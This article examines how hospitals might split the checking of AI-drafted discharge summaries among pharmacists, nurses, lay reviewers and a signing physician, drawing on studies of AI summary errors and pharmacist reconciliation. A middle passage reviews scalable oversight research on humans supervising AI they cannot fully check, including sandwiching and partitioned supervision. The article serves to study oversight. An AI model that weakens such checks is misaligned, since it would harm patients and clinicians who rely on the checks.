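# Dividing the verification of clinical summaries among nurses, pharmacists and less-expert reviewers

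## Clinical summaries, their reviewers and the idea of dividing the check

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's hospital stay or condition that a clinician writes from a much longer record. The two main kinds are discharge summaries, which describe the stay for the doctors who see the patient next, and handoff notes, which clinicians use to transfer a patient's care at a change of shift or ward. Hospitals increasingly use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to draft these documents, and they usually expect a busy physician to check each draft before signing it. They could instead divide the check by role. A pharmacist would verify the medicines, a nurse the care and handoff content, and a person with less clinical training the facts that anyone can look up.

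### What the documents contain

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires six components in a discharge summary. According to *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital*, these are the reason for hospitalization, the significant findings, the procedures and treatment, the patient's condition at discharge, the instructions to patient and family, and the attending physician's signature. The narrative part, which doctors call the hospital course, takes the most work to write and is the part AI tools usually draft.

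*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) lists the readers of these summaries as primary care physicians, clinicians in skilled nursing facilities, consulting physicians and, increasingly, patients. Many of them have little other information, since hospital and outpatient doctors communicate directly only 23 to 38 percent of the time, according to studies cited in *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*.

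Doctors were leaving information out of clinical summaries long before AI wrote any of them. *What makes a “successful” or “unsuccessful” discharge letter?* found that 82 percent of the British letters it analysed named the patient's medicines, but only 57 percent gave the changes to them. Reasons for those changes appeared in 32 percent of the letters that general practitioners (GPs) rated successful and 18 percent of those they rated unsuccessful. A reviewer who checked only the information present would pass most of these letters despite the omissions.

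A handoff note is used for a shorter time and usually has a single reader, the colleague who takes over. Many hospitals structure it with I-PASS. *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* (2026) lists the parts of I-PASS as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming clinician restates the plan, so the handoff already includes a small check by a second person. Good evidence supports I-PASS, though *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* cautions that the original studies mostly covered trainee doctors in academic children's medicine.

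### How a draft reaches the physician who signs

Even without AI, the physician responsible for a discharge summary often did not write it. At the hospital described in *A Quality Improvement Approach to Improving Discharge Documentation*, doctors in training fill in a template during the stay, a resident signs it, and the attending physician co-signs and may edit it. Writing a summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to April Liang, a Stanford hospital physician, in Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*.

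An AI tool writes the first draft. In Stanford's ten-week pilot in 2025, the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received an email every morning with a draft for each of their patients, which they were free to ignore. Other hospitals put the draft inside the electronic record. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool at a Dutch academic hospital, where clinicians must review and edit the text in routine use. The tested version used the clinical notes and problem list. It had laboratory results and imaging findings only where a note mentioned them, so a reviewer who opened the results could see information the model didn't have.

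England has a similar arrangement. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice* describes a draft letter that the clinician reviews and finalises before it goes to the patient and the GP. EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* reported that the tool was live at two London hospital trusts by spring 2026. Doctors' groups wanted more evidence that the tool was safe before it was used more widely, according to Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026).

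All these workflows end with a final signer, the clinician who takes responsibility for the finished document. The checks this person must make before signing are not fully settled. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026) compares official guidance on AI scribes, a related kind of tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Regulators agree that verification by the clinician is the main safeguard, but they define it differently. One Australian body wants the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", which covers omissions. Another leaves responsibility for quality and accuracy with the clinician.

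### Why checking is costly

A claim is one statement in a summary that a reviewer can judge true or false against the source record (the notes, orders, results and medication lists being summarized). To judge a claim, the reviewer has to go back to the record, which the summary was meant to save people from reading.

A patient's record can be very long. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes already on file when patients arrived at two emergency departments of one American health system. For patients then admitted to general care in 2022, the median was 541 notes and 95,411 words, which would take more than six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Nobody reads all of this to check a discharge summary, and much of what the summary covers happened after arrival. The count excludes notes from the stay itself, as well as laboratory and radiology reports.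 The record is also awkward to search because about 80 percent of it is free text, according to an estimate in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*.

How much of the record a reviewer needs depends on the type of error. For an inaccuracy (a fact stated wrongly) or a fabrication (a statement with no basis in the record), the reviewer can start from a sentence in the summary. An omission is a needed fact left out, so there is no sentence to start from, and the reviewer can find it only by already knowing the patient or by reading widely in the record. Physicians in the Stanford pilot reported omissions more often than any other fault. Some tools now link each statement to the note it came from, which Subramanian and Rosner regard as a key feature for clinicians short of time. These links help reviewers check stated facts faster but are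 much less useful for finding omissions.

Subramanian and Rosner commented on a simulation in which residents had ten minutes to review each record and three to edit the summary. Fabrications remained after the editing. The commentators suspect that the short time and unfamiliar patients made subtle errors hard to see. Physicians may also misjudge the work involved. Those in the Stanford pilot believed they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the time logs showed that they saved at most three. The Stanford researchers attribute this difference to revising a draft feeling like less effort than writing one. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish how carefully anyone checked the drafts.

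Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, use "oversight asymmetry" to describe the general problem of a hospital expecting a particular person to verify an AI output when that person lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it. They draw on 64 public Reddit threads, only seven of them about AI documentation or communication, so the study is better at suggesting mechanisms than at measuring them. In one counterexample, a clinician always read and corrected the AI summary and still estimated that the tool had at least halved the time spent.

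### Two kinds of check

British pharmacy divides the checking of medicines into a clinical check and an accuracy check. Boughen and Fenn (2020), in *Practice, Skill Mix, and Education*, describe the final accuracy check as a nonclinical check of prescribed and dispensed medicines, which a trained pharmacy technician can carry out. The pharmacist does the clinical check, judging whether the medicine is appropriate for the patient. Skills for Health, which publishes competence standards for British health workers, places the accuracy check after the clinical one and expects the checker to recognise when to refer a problem to someone else.

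Applied to clinical summaries, an accuracy check tests whether a claim matches its source, not whether the care was right. A clinical check covers whether the claim makes medical sense and whether something important is missing. If a summary gives the same dose of a blood thinner as the discharge order, the claim passes the accuracy check. The clinical check covers whether that dose is safe for someone with failing kidneys.

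A summary can match the patient's record and still omit what the next clinician needs to know. In one of the threads that Atiku and colleagues studied, a rehabilitation clinician had received a well-written AI discharge summary that listed the medicines the hospital had started but gave no reason for the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician could not tell whether the patient had had a seizure. Comparing the summary with the medication record, which showed what the patient had been given, would have found nothing wrong.

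The analogy with pharmacy is imperfect because a pharmacy technician compares a product with one prescription, while a reviewer checks a summary against many documents, some of them outdated or contradictory. Deciding which documents to believe can take clinical judgement.

### What each reviewer can judge

Pharmacists are trained to judge whether a drug and dose suit the patient and whether two drugs conflict. Much of their work at discharge is medication reconciliation, which means comparing the patient's medication lists, such as the list from home, the hospital's orders and the discharge prescription, and resolving every difference.

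Pharmacy technicians in Great Britain train for two years, mostly on the job. Pharmacists there originally did reconciliation but have delegated it to technicians, and by 2020 training in it had been available to technicians for about ten years. Boughen and Fenn cite small studies in which technicians in extended roles were more accurate than pharmacists and other professionals, probably because they had one specific job and fewer competing demands. These results are encouraging for narrow checking, though Boughen and Fenn call the evidence very limited and ask for larger studies.

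Nurses are trained to observe patients, carry out care and teach families to continue it at home. Some of what they know never reaches the record. In posts that Atiku and colleagues read, nurses and parents described readiness for discharge as building up over the stay through feeding milestones, repeated bedside observation and conversations about what the family can manage. One parent recalled that when a physician proposed removing an infant's feeding tube, nurses argued successfully for waiting another day. A nurse may therefore spot a claim in a summary that matches the record but is wrong about the patient. Other staff know different parts of the discharge plan. *Twelve Tips for Preparing a Surgical Discharge Summary* mentions case managers, who arrange what the patient needs after discharge, as well as therapists and wound-care teams.

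Medical transcriptionists type up doctors' dictation, and many now correct text produced by speech recognition software. They learn medical vocabulary and document formats, and become skilled at noticing words that do not fit. They do not learn to judge treatment, so the accuracy check suits them best.

Physicians are trained to diagnose and to weigh the whole case, including how a laboratory result affects drug treatment and how a drug affects the follow-up plan. This broad training is a better reason to have them sign the summary than to have them confirm every date and dose in it.

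More checking is not automatically better. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service advises that a check may not always be the most appropriate way to make the use of medicines safer. It leaves each organisation to assess the steps of its own process.

### Splitting judgements and supervising AI

AI researchers call the general idea task decomposition. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses the term for breaking a large task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones if needed, until a person can reliably oversee each one. This suits a discharge summary to the extent that its claims are independent. Where the meaning of one claim depends on another, someone has to recombine the parts.

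Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use narrow expertise differently. They start from the fact that a cardiologist can often rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. In their protocol, each multiple-choice question goes to one randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the answer in his or her own field is correct. A "no" marks one option as wrong. If questions have K options and an AI system avoids the rejected option in a share q of cases, they estimate its accuracy as (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q at 90 percent, the estimate is 70 percent. This method needs more labels than full answers would. In this example, it takes about 386 rejections to match the precision of 100 full answers. Narrow verdicts can therefore be combined into a sound measurement of a system that no single specialist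 could grade. But the measurement is an average over many questions, and a hospital also has to know whether each individual summary is right.

Both approaches belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. The first, from 2016, concerns making good use of limited human oversight, which fits the hurried physician who could check everything with enough time. The second, from 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. This is closer to the position of a technician or transcriptionist, who could not check everything even with unlimited time. The field is still young, and the same paper finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in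 production.

Sandwiching is an experimental design for testing whether oversight of this kind works. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes its three parties. The non-experts understand the task but lack some of the skill or knowledge to do it reliably. The model has most of what they lack, but they cannot rely on it to use that ability properly. The experts can do or judge the task unaided, so the model's ability falls between that of the two groups. The non-experts work with the model until they are confident in the result, without any help from the experts, including their existing writing. The experts judge the result only once the non-experts have finished. In a medical example that Bowman and colleagues take from Cotra,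 the question is whether people who are not clinicians could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

A divided check in a hospital partly resembles a sandwiching experiment. Each reviewer is competent in only part of the summary. A pharmacist, for example, is an expert on the blood thinner but close to a non-expert on the wound-care plan. Each reviewer might work with an AI checker, a model that compares the summary with its source record and flags possible errors. The hospital's task is easier because its reviewers, unlike the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment, would have the source record, which experts wrote, and a physician would still sign at the end. But a hospital cannot let its reviewers fail in order to learn from the failure, as an experiment can, because a patient is waiting to go home.

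Few studies have directly tested whether narrow reviewers with AI help can verify specialist content well enough for a final signer to rely on them. Most of the evidence comes from pharmacy, nursing and transcription, where people already divide this kind of checking, and from experiments outside hospitals.

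## Splitting a summary into claims and assigning them

To divide the checking of a summary, a hospital has to split a page or two of prose into pieces that different people can judge separately. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried this with novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. They trained a language model to summarize short passages, then batches of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. During training, people judged each summary only against its immediate source, either a passage of the book or a batch of lower-level summaries, so they could work quickly without having read the book. Judgements from people who had read every book in full would each have cost more than 50 times as much. Anyone who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could also trace it back through the layers to the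 original passage.

People who had read the books nevertheless rated summaries of 40 whole books well below the output of any separate step, because mistakes from each layer carried through to the final summary. A hospital runs the same risk if every reviewer approves one part and nobody looks at the whole. A hospital would split a summary by subject and give each subject to someone trained in it, whereas Wu and colleagues split books by position, so every rater did the same kind of work on a different passage.

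### From prose to assigned claims

Researchers have tried most of the necessary steps separately, but apparently not the full sequence in a working hospital.

Verification starts with splitting the summary into claims. A drafted line such as "Stopped apixaban on admission because of bleeding; continued furosemide 80 mg daily" contains at least four: that the team stopped apixaban, that it did so on admission, that bleeding was the reason, and that the patient still takes 80 mg of furosemide a day. A single verdict on the whole line would not show which of these is wrong. Some AI checkers split text automatically, but there is no standard for how much a single claim should cover. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which the number of facts per sentence differed by a factor of up to 2.6, depending on which language model split the text.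 An error rate per claim therefore means little unless everyone splits text by the same rules.

A claim can also be misread without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. Wu and colleagues' model, given only that passage, described this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance. Each clinical claim should therefore include the drug, the date and any other details needed to make its meaning clear, even if the original sentence left them to the context.

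Each claim must then be matched to the document that can settle it. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency department notes. One summary misreported a dose of acetaminophen that a doctor had ordered but the patient never received. A reviewer who checked such a claim against the order would pass it, while one who checked the record of medicines given would catch the error. In two other summaries, GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. It described one of these patients as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, although the doctors had already decided that the patient could safely go home. Hospitals need rules for conflicting sources, for example that a later plan replaces an earlier one and that a laboratory report outranks a note quoting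 it.

Whoever assigns a claim also has to decide whether it needs an accuracy check, a clinical check or both. A reviewer can check "Creatinine 1.7 at discharge" just by comparing it with the laboratory report, but "Kidney function has recovered" needs someone who can interpret a series of results. A discharge dose usually needs both checks.

A claim's scope depends largely on its source and the kind of check it needs. A person without clinical training can confirm a date in the appointment system, while a claim about how a wound is healing should go to a nurse. Some claims depend on sources from two scopes, and the assignment should record both. Sending such a claim only to the more obvious reviewer saves time but risks missing a cross-scope error, which only someone who combines information from two or more scopes can see.

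None of these steps catches omissions, so reviewers also need a list of facts that the summary should include. Grolleau and colleagues built such lists for 30 Stanford patients. Senior physicians read each patient's existing discharge summary and chose three facts that a good summary had to include, such as a new diagnosis, a change in treatment or an essential follow-up step. They could accept, edit or discard suggestions from a language model. The researchers then used an automated check to look for each fact in AI-written summaries, with a panel of seven physicians as the standard for a subset. By the automated count, GPT-4o included 48 percent of the facts when it received all the notes at once and 65 percent when it built the summary in several steps.

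This method replaces a vague question about completeness with a few yes-or-no questions. However, it covers only the facts that the physicians thought to list, and they drew those facts from a summary that a doctor had already written. When AI writes the first draft, there is no such summary, so somebody has to build the list from the record. Dividing that job by role makes it more manageable. The pharmacist can list every medicine that changed, the nurse can list wounds, devices and the help the patient will need at home, and the person checking look-up facts can list results that are still pending. It is probably best to make these lists before reading the draft, because a fluent draft can make its selection of facts seem complete.

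Reviewers would still miss some omissions. Wu and colleagues point out that a theme in a novel can build up through details that are each too minor to appear in a chapter summary. A clinical equivalent might be a patient's slow loss of strength over two weeks of individually unremarkable nursing notes.

### An invented case

In an invented case, a 79-year-old woman has heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. She takes apixaban, a blood thinner that lowers that risk, and furosemide, which removes excess fluid. She has also been taking ibuprofen for knee pain. She comes into hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

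A gastroenterologist treats the ulcer, attributes it to the ibuprofen and takes a biopsy. The team pauses the apixaban until a clinic review in two weeks, when the biopsy result should be back. It also halves the furosemide to 40 mg a day. During the stay, the patient develops a pressure injury (bedsore) on one heel.

An AI draft of a patient's discharge summary contains 40 claims and has six errors. A pharmacist checks the 14 claims about medicines, a nurse checks the 8 about nursing care, and a reviewer without clinical training checks 10 facts that can be looked up, such as dates, laboratory values and appointments. The physician who will sign the summary checks the remaining 8, which concern clinical reasoning.

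| Error in the draft | Type | Source that settles it | Scope that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furosemide at the old dose of 80 mg | Inaccuracy | Discharge prescription | Medicines |
| No mention of the pressure injury | Omission | Nurses' skin assessments | Nursing care |
| Creatinine of 1.1 instead of 1.7 | Inaccuracy | Laboratory report | Look-up facts |
| Apixaban "stopped" when the team only held it pending review | Inaccuracy | Discharge prescription and gastroenterologist's plan, read together | Medicines and clinical reasoning combined |
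| No mention of the pending biopsy | Omission | List of outstanding results | Look-up facts |
| Bleed blamed on apixaban instead of ibuprofen | Inaccuracy | Gastroenterologist's notes | Clinical reasoning |

Only four of these errors are in the 40 claims. Reviewers who only marked each claim right or wrong would miss the pressure injury on the heel and the biopsy, even if they marked every claim correctly. The nurse may well remember the pressure injury, but all eight nursing claims in the draft are correct, so nothing on the page prompts the nurse to mention it. The biopsy is easy to find in the list of outstanding results, but reviewers could easily miss it unless opening that list is part of their job.

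The furosemide and creatinine errors are the simplest to check, because each reviewer can compare two numbers. The cause of the bleed takes more judgement. An emergency doctor may have suspected apixaban on the first day, before the gastroenterologist looked at the ulcer, and someone has to decide which explanation to accept. If the summary gives the wrong cause, the patient may go home and start taking ibuprofen again.

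### Why the apixaban error crosses scopes

The pharmacist finds apixaban on the list from home but not on the discharge prescription, which is consistent with the draft's word "stopped". The reviewer with the look-up facts correctly confirms that the patient has a clinic appointment in two weeks, but the draft doesn't give the reason for it. The physician finds it reasonable that a patient who has just bled is no longer taking a blood thinner. A reviewer can catch the mistake only by connecting the missing prescription with the gastroenterologist's plan to reconsider the drug. Otherwise, the patient's own doctor may treat the decision as final and leave her without protection against a stroke.

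The other errors make the false apixaban status harder to notice. If apixaban caused the bleed, stopping it for good would be reasonable, so the false explanation makes the false status seem plausible. The missing biopsy also removes a clue that a decision is still open. The creatinine value matters too, because doctors consider kidney function when choosing an apixaban dose. If the physician corrects the claim about what caused the bleed, someone should recheck the apixaban claim, even if the pharmacist has already approved it. The assignment therefore has to record which claims depend on one another.

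Medication reconciliation arguably includes finding out why a drug has disappeared from the list. If a hospital's pharmacists read the specialists' notes for every missing drug, they could catch this error alone. Whether an error crosses reviewers' scopes therefore depends partly on how the hospital defines those scopes. Wider scopes leave fewer gaps between reviewers but give each reviewer more to read, which reduces the benefit of dividing the work.

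Real AI summaries contain errors much like this one. Grolleau and colleagues describe a patient who switched from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban. The AI summary recorded only that the patient started apixaban, so a later doctor would not learn of the earlier treatment or why it was changed. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) found that most fabrications in the medication section concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed, and few concerned the drug itself. In one letter, vitamin D was on the admission list but not the discharge list, and the model labelled it "unchanged".

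The only summary in the Stanford pilot that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm had a similar fault. It correctly described a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment and that the oral drug was meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader could easily have thought the oral drug was continuing the treatment. Independent reviewers later concluded that the summary posed no risk, so the severity of the error was open to dispute. None of these studies divided the checking, so they don't show how often reviewers who each check part of a summary would miss such errors.

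### The errors in real AI summaries

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco, offers the most direct comparison with doctors' own writing. Twenty-two physicians reviewed two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by a physician and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors and the physicians' summaries 1.82. Individual errors were about equally harmful in both, scoring roughly 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 7. Six AI errors and five physician errors could have caused permanent harm. The reviewers found the AI summaries more concise but less comprehensive, which suggests that omissions deserve particular attention. All the stays lasted three to six days, so the results may not hold for long and complicated admissions.

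In the Stanford pilot, physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and fabrications in 2 percent. They rated 88 of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. These physicians were treating the patients and commenting during their working day, so the figures include only the errors they happened to notice. Comparing the Stanford and UCSF figures does not show whether AI drafts improved between the studies, because UCSF reported the average number of errors per summary and Stanford reported the percentage of summaries with an error.

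The Dutch evaluation by Mehri and colleagues covered 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments. Reviewers rated the AI versions about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. The AI versions were shorter, averaging 124 words against 204. Of the 20 least complete, ten lacked part of the clinical course, nine the management plan, seven additional diagnostic tests and five medication details. A hospital that concentrated its reviewers on medicines would therefore leave many of the gaps unexamined.

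The Dutch reviewers identified no fabrications, but this is weak evidence that there were none. They did not have access to the patients' full records, so they could not have distinguished a fluent fabrication from an accurate sentence. A narrow reviewer who receives a section of the summary without its sources has the same limitation.

Williams and colleagues recorded where in the summary each error occurred, which is more useful for assigning scopes. They used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and only 33 of its 100 summaries were free of errors. Inaccuracies and fabrications were most common in the plan. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, followed by the history of the complaint. In 11 cases GPT-4 invented details of outpatient follow-up, such as specialist appointments that nobody had arranged. A reviewer without clinical training could check many of these against a booking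 system, though a clinician needs to check the plan as a whole. GPT-4 fabricated information in 42 percent of summaries, partly because of the research method. In 15 cases it filled in words redacted for privacy, which would not happen with an ordinary hospital record.

Other apparent errors are also easy to look up. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons made 150 comparisons and gave one of the two lowest marks for correctness 35 times. Of those 35 marks, 26 were in cases "initially interpreted as" errors in the number of days since the operation. That wording suggests some may not have been errors.

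For the largest recent count of errors, reported in *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and obtained 565 notes. An AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidates, and a third settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 candidates, and 31.3 percent of the notes had at least one. The researchers build commercial evaluation tools but used none of them for the count.

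The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the clinician had specified. Another listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen the patient was taking. The next largest group was invented names and sexes, which a hospital record would normally supply. When these and invented dates are excluded, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent.

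The types of error carry over to discharge summaries better than the rates do. A scribe captures one conversation, while a tool that drafts a discharge summary has to reconcile many notes. The products also had no patient records to draw on, and none of the consultations took place on a hospital ward. But either kind of tool could fill a gap with a plausible detail or record a planned test as already done. The second error accounted for 32 findings across all three products, and in a discharge summary it could lead the next doctor to assume that someone had already arranged and reviewed a test the patient still needs.

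### Writing down what counts as an error

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their count depended on the instructions to the reviewers. They had the same AI model review 1,295 of the candidate errors twice with the same evidence. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, for example if the note had only paraphrased the conversation or the difference was clinically unimportant. The lenient instruction was to uphold it if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even over a minor or arguable point. The model upheld 9.3 percent of the candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0 percent under the lenient one. With the full strict panel, 27.8 percent of the sampled notes were counted as having an error, compared with 96.5 percent under the lenient instruction.

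Neither figure is the true error rate. Two clinicians reviewed 13 candidate errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine. This suggests that their standard was closer to the lenient one. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

The experiment used AI reviewers, and human reviewers might be less sensitive to a change of wording, but a similar problem could arise when people divide a check. If the pharmacist rejects every arguable flag and the nurse reports every imperfection, the nursing section will look far less reliable than the medication section even if the two are equally accurate. The hospital might then move staff to the wrong section.

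Under the strict standard, the model panel upheld 32.2 percent of suspected errors in doses or measured values, 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications and only 6.1 percent of suspected omissions. Reviewers can check a dose by looking at the text, but to judge an omission they must decide what should have been included. This supports separating accuracy checks from clinical checks. However, the pattern depends partly on how strict the review is. Under the lenient instruction, the differences between categories shrank, and the share upheld for text under the wrong heading rose from 4.3 to 88.5 percent.

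Misplaced text is a particular problem when people read only part of a summary. Fox and colleagues examined 40 suspected omissions that the panel had rejected and found that in 10 cases the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Suppose a draft mentions a pressure injury in the account of the hospital stay but not under nursing care. A nurse who reads only the nursing section will report an omission, and a physician who reads everything will not. Each is right by a different standard, so the hospital has to decide beforehand whether a fact that appears only in another section counts as omitted.

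Clinicians disagree even when they have the whole text and the same questions. Deschepper and colleagues at Ghent University Hospital asked 31 clinicians to evaluate AI summaries of 30 real discharge letters that had been altered to protect privacy. Median agreement between pairs of clinicians was 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here, so this figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. Agreement on content was still clearly weakest for medicines, with a median of 69.4 percent, compared with 91.9 percent for medical history.

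The clinicians disagreed partly because the model's prompt included the phrase "show temporary medication", which they interpreted in different ways. Some marked answers wrong that others accepted, even when the model had made no mistake. Pharmacists might agree with one another more than this mixed group did, but we can't tell from this study because nearly all the participants were physicians.

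More specific questions seem to help reviewers agree. When Grolleau and colleagues asked physicians only whether a named fact was present or absent, a single physician's agreement with the rest of the panel averaged a kappa of 0.67. Williams and colleagues gave their reviewers written definitions. For example, a false statement counted as a fabrication only if the correct value appeared nowhere in the source. Pairs of reviewers agreed in more than 90 percent of cases before any discussion. Percent agreement is a simpler measure than kappa, and it was high partly because most sections had no errors to disagree about. The three studies set different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

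Under the strict instruction, a reviewer could defend saying apixaban was "stopped" as a loose paraphrase of "held", since the patient leaves without the drug either way. A hospital could rule this out with a written standard requiring the summary to state, for every regular medicine missing from the discharge prescription, whether the team has ended or paused it and who will decide whether to restart it. To apply that standard, the pharmacist would have to find the gastroenterologist's plan, so the error would fall within the pharmacist's scope.

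## Assigning the medication section to pharmacists

Pharmacists in many hospitals already reconcile each patient's medicines at discharge. Some hospitals have also asked pharmacists to correct or write the medication section of the discharge summary. Researchers have tested these arrangements mainly where doctors wrote the rest of the summary without AI.

### From the home list to the summary

Reconciliation starts with a list of the medicines the patient was taking before admission, because every later comparison depends on it. *Effectiveness of pharmacist-led medication reconciliation on medication errors at hospital discharge* (Jošt, Kerec Kos and colleagues, 2024) describes how pharmacists at a Slovenian hospital built this list, which pharmacists call the best possible medication history. They read the available medical and pharmacy records, then interviewed the patient or a caregiver.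 For the woman in the invented case, the interview matters most for the ibuprofen, because she may have bought it without a prescription and it might not appear in any medical or pharmacy record.

Mistakes in this first list often last the whole stay. *REAMINAS* followed 215 discrepancies that staff had left unresolved on an emergency admission ward, and 137 of them, mostly omitted drugs, reappeared in the discharge letter. An AI tool that drafts from the hospital's notes would repeat such an omission, and a reviewer who compared the draft only with those notes would miss it.

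The pharmacist next compares the history with the inpatient orders and the discharge prescription. The woman's furosemide dose is 80 mg on the home list and 40 mg on the discharge prescription. The draft lists 80 mg, so a reviewer who checked only the home list would approve the error.

Almost every patient has differences of this kind, since doctors change treatment in hospital. In the Slovenian trial, 97.8 percent of patients had at least one at discharge. Jošt and colleagues called a difference intentional if the records showed a medical reason for it, and unintentional if they did not. They counted all unintentional differences as medication errors, along with intentional ones that the discharge letter did not explain. This standard is strict but sensible, because the patient's own doctor cannot tell an unexplained change from a mistake.

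The halved furosemide dose is probably intentional, since someone wrote an order for it, but the order may not give the reason. The team might have been worried about her kidneys or about low blood pressure after the bleed. A pharmacist could suggest either explanation but has to ask the prescriber which is right and who will decide whether to raise the dose again.

Writing down a plausible reason for a medication change without asking is risky. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated patient record, which stated that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. In fact, the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that measures control. The AI summary gave the correct drug and direction of change, and the reviewer found the mistake only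 by going back to the full record.

Apixaban is harder to classify. It is missing from the discharge prescription, the record contains a medical reason (the bleed), and the draft states that reason. Under the Slovenian definitions, this is an intentional change with an explanation, whether or not it is permanent, so a pharmacist who applied the definitions literally would accept the word "stopped".

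Other researchers do record this. Soudah, Percival and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating time-based outcomes of a pharmacist–doctor collaborative discharge medication reconciliation model*, counted withheld medicines separately from those doctors had stopped. The protocol for *Improved Medication communication and Patient involvement At Care Transitions (IMPACT-care)* requires the pharmacist to record each change's planned duration and follow-up, and the reason if known. Either approach would lead the pharmacist to look for the gastroenterologist's plan.

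The pharmacist still could not decide alone when the woman should restart apixaban. The gastroenterologist or the physician in charge has to decide, because the timing depends on how the ulcer heals and how high her risk of stroke is. To explain why she must stop taking ibuprofen, the pharmacist needs the gastroenterologist's conclusion that it caused the ulcer. That conclusion contradicts the draft's account of the bleed, so the pharmacist should report the contradiction to the final signer, who is responsible for that account.

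### When pharmacists write the section

The main evidence for giving pharmacists the medication section is a trial at the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne, reported in *Reducing medication errors in hospital discharge summaries* (Tong, Roman and colleagues, 2017). The hospital's general medical unit had four subunits with equivalent staff rosters, and the researchers randomly assigned two to each arm. In one arm, doctors wrote the whole summary as usual. In the other, a pharmacist wrote the medication plan, which listed all the patient's medicines and known adverse reactions, gave the reason for each new medicine, and explained every change or withdrawal. A medical officer then endorsed the plan, according to the trial's entry in the Australian and New Zealand trial registry (ANZCTR).

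An assessor not involved in the patients' care checked 832 summaries for medication errors. The assessor found at least one error in 265 of the 431 summaries that doctors wrote (61.5 percent) and in 60 of the 401 with a pharmacist's plan (15 percent). The hospital avoided one summary with an error for roughly every two plans pharmacists wrote.

| Type of error | Doctors' summaries (431 patients) | Pharmacists' plans (401 patients) |
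|---|---|---|
| Omitted drug | 547 | 71 |
| Wrong frequency | 211 | 13 |
| Wrong or unnecessary drug | 75 | 3 |
| Wrong dose | 65 | 9 |

More than half of the errors in the doctors' summaries came from only 57 patients, each with five or more errors. Some of those summaries may have lacked much of the medication list. Other errors were the reverse of the apixaban error. Doctors listed as current some drugs that the team had stopped in hospital, including warfarin for a patient who kept falling.

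A panel of two physicians and a senior pharmacist rated the risk of each error without knowing who had written the summary. By their ratings, 48 of the doctors' summaries had a high or extreme risk error, compared with six of the pharmacists'. The assessor who looked for the errors knew who had written each summary and might have searched the doctors' summaries harder. The panel could not correct for that because it saw only the errors the assessor had found. This bias may have widened the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 46 percentage points. Each arm had only two subunits, so differences between teams could also have affected the result.

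Before the trial changed who wrote the medication section, a pharmacist was already involved in every discharge from this unit during working hours, but that was evidently not enough to keep errors out of the summaries.

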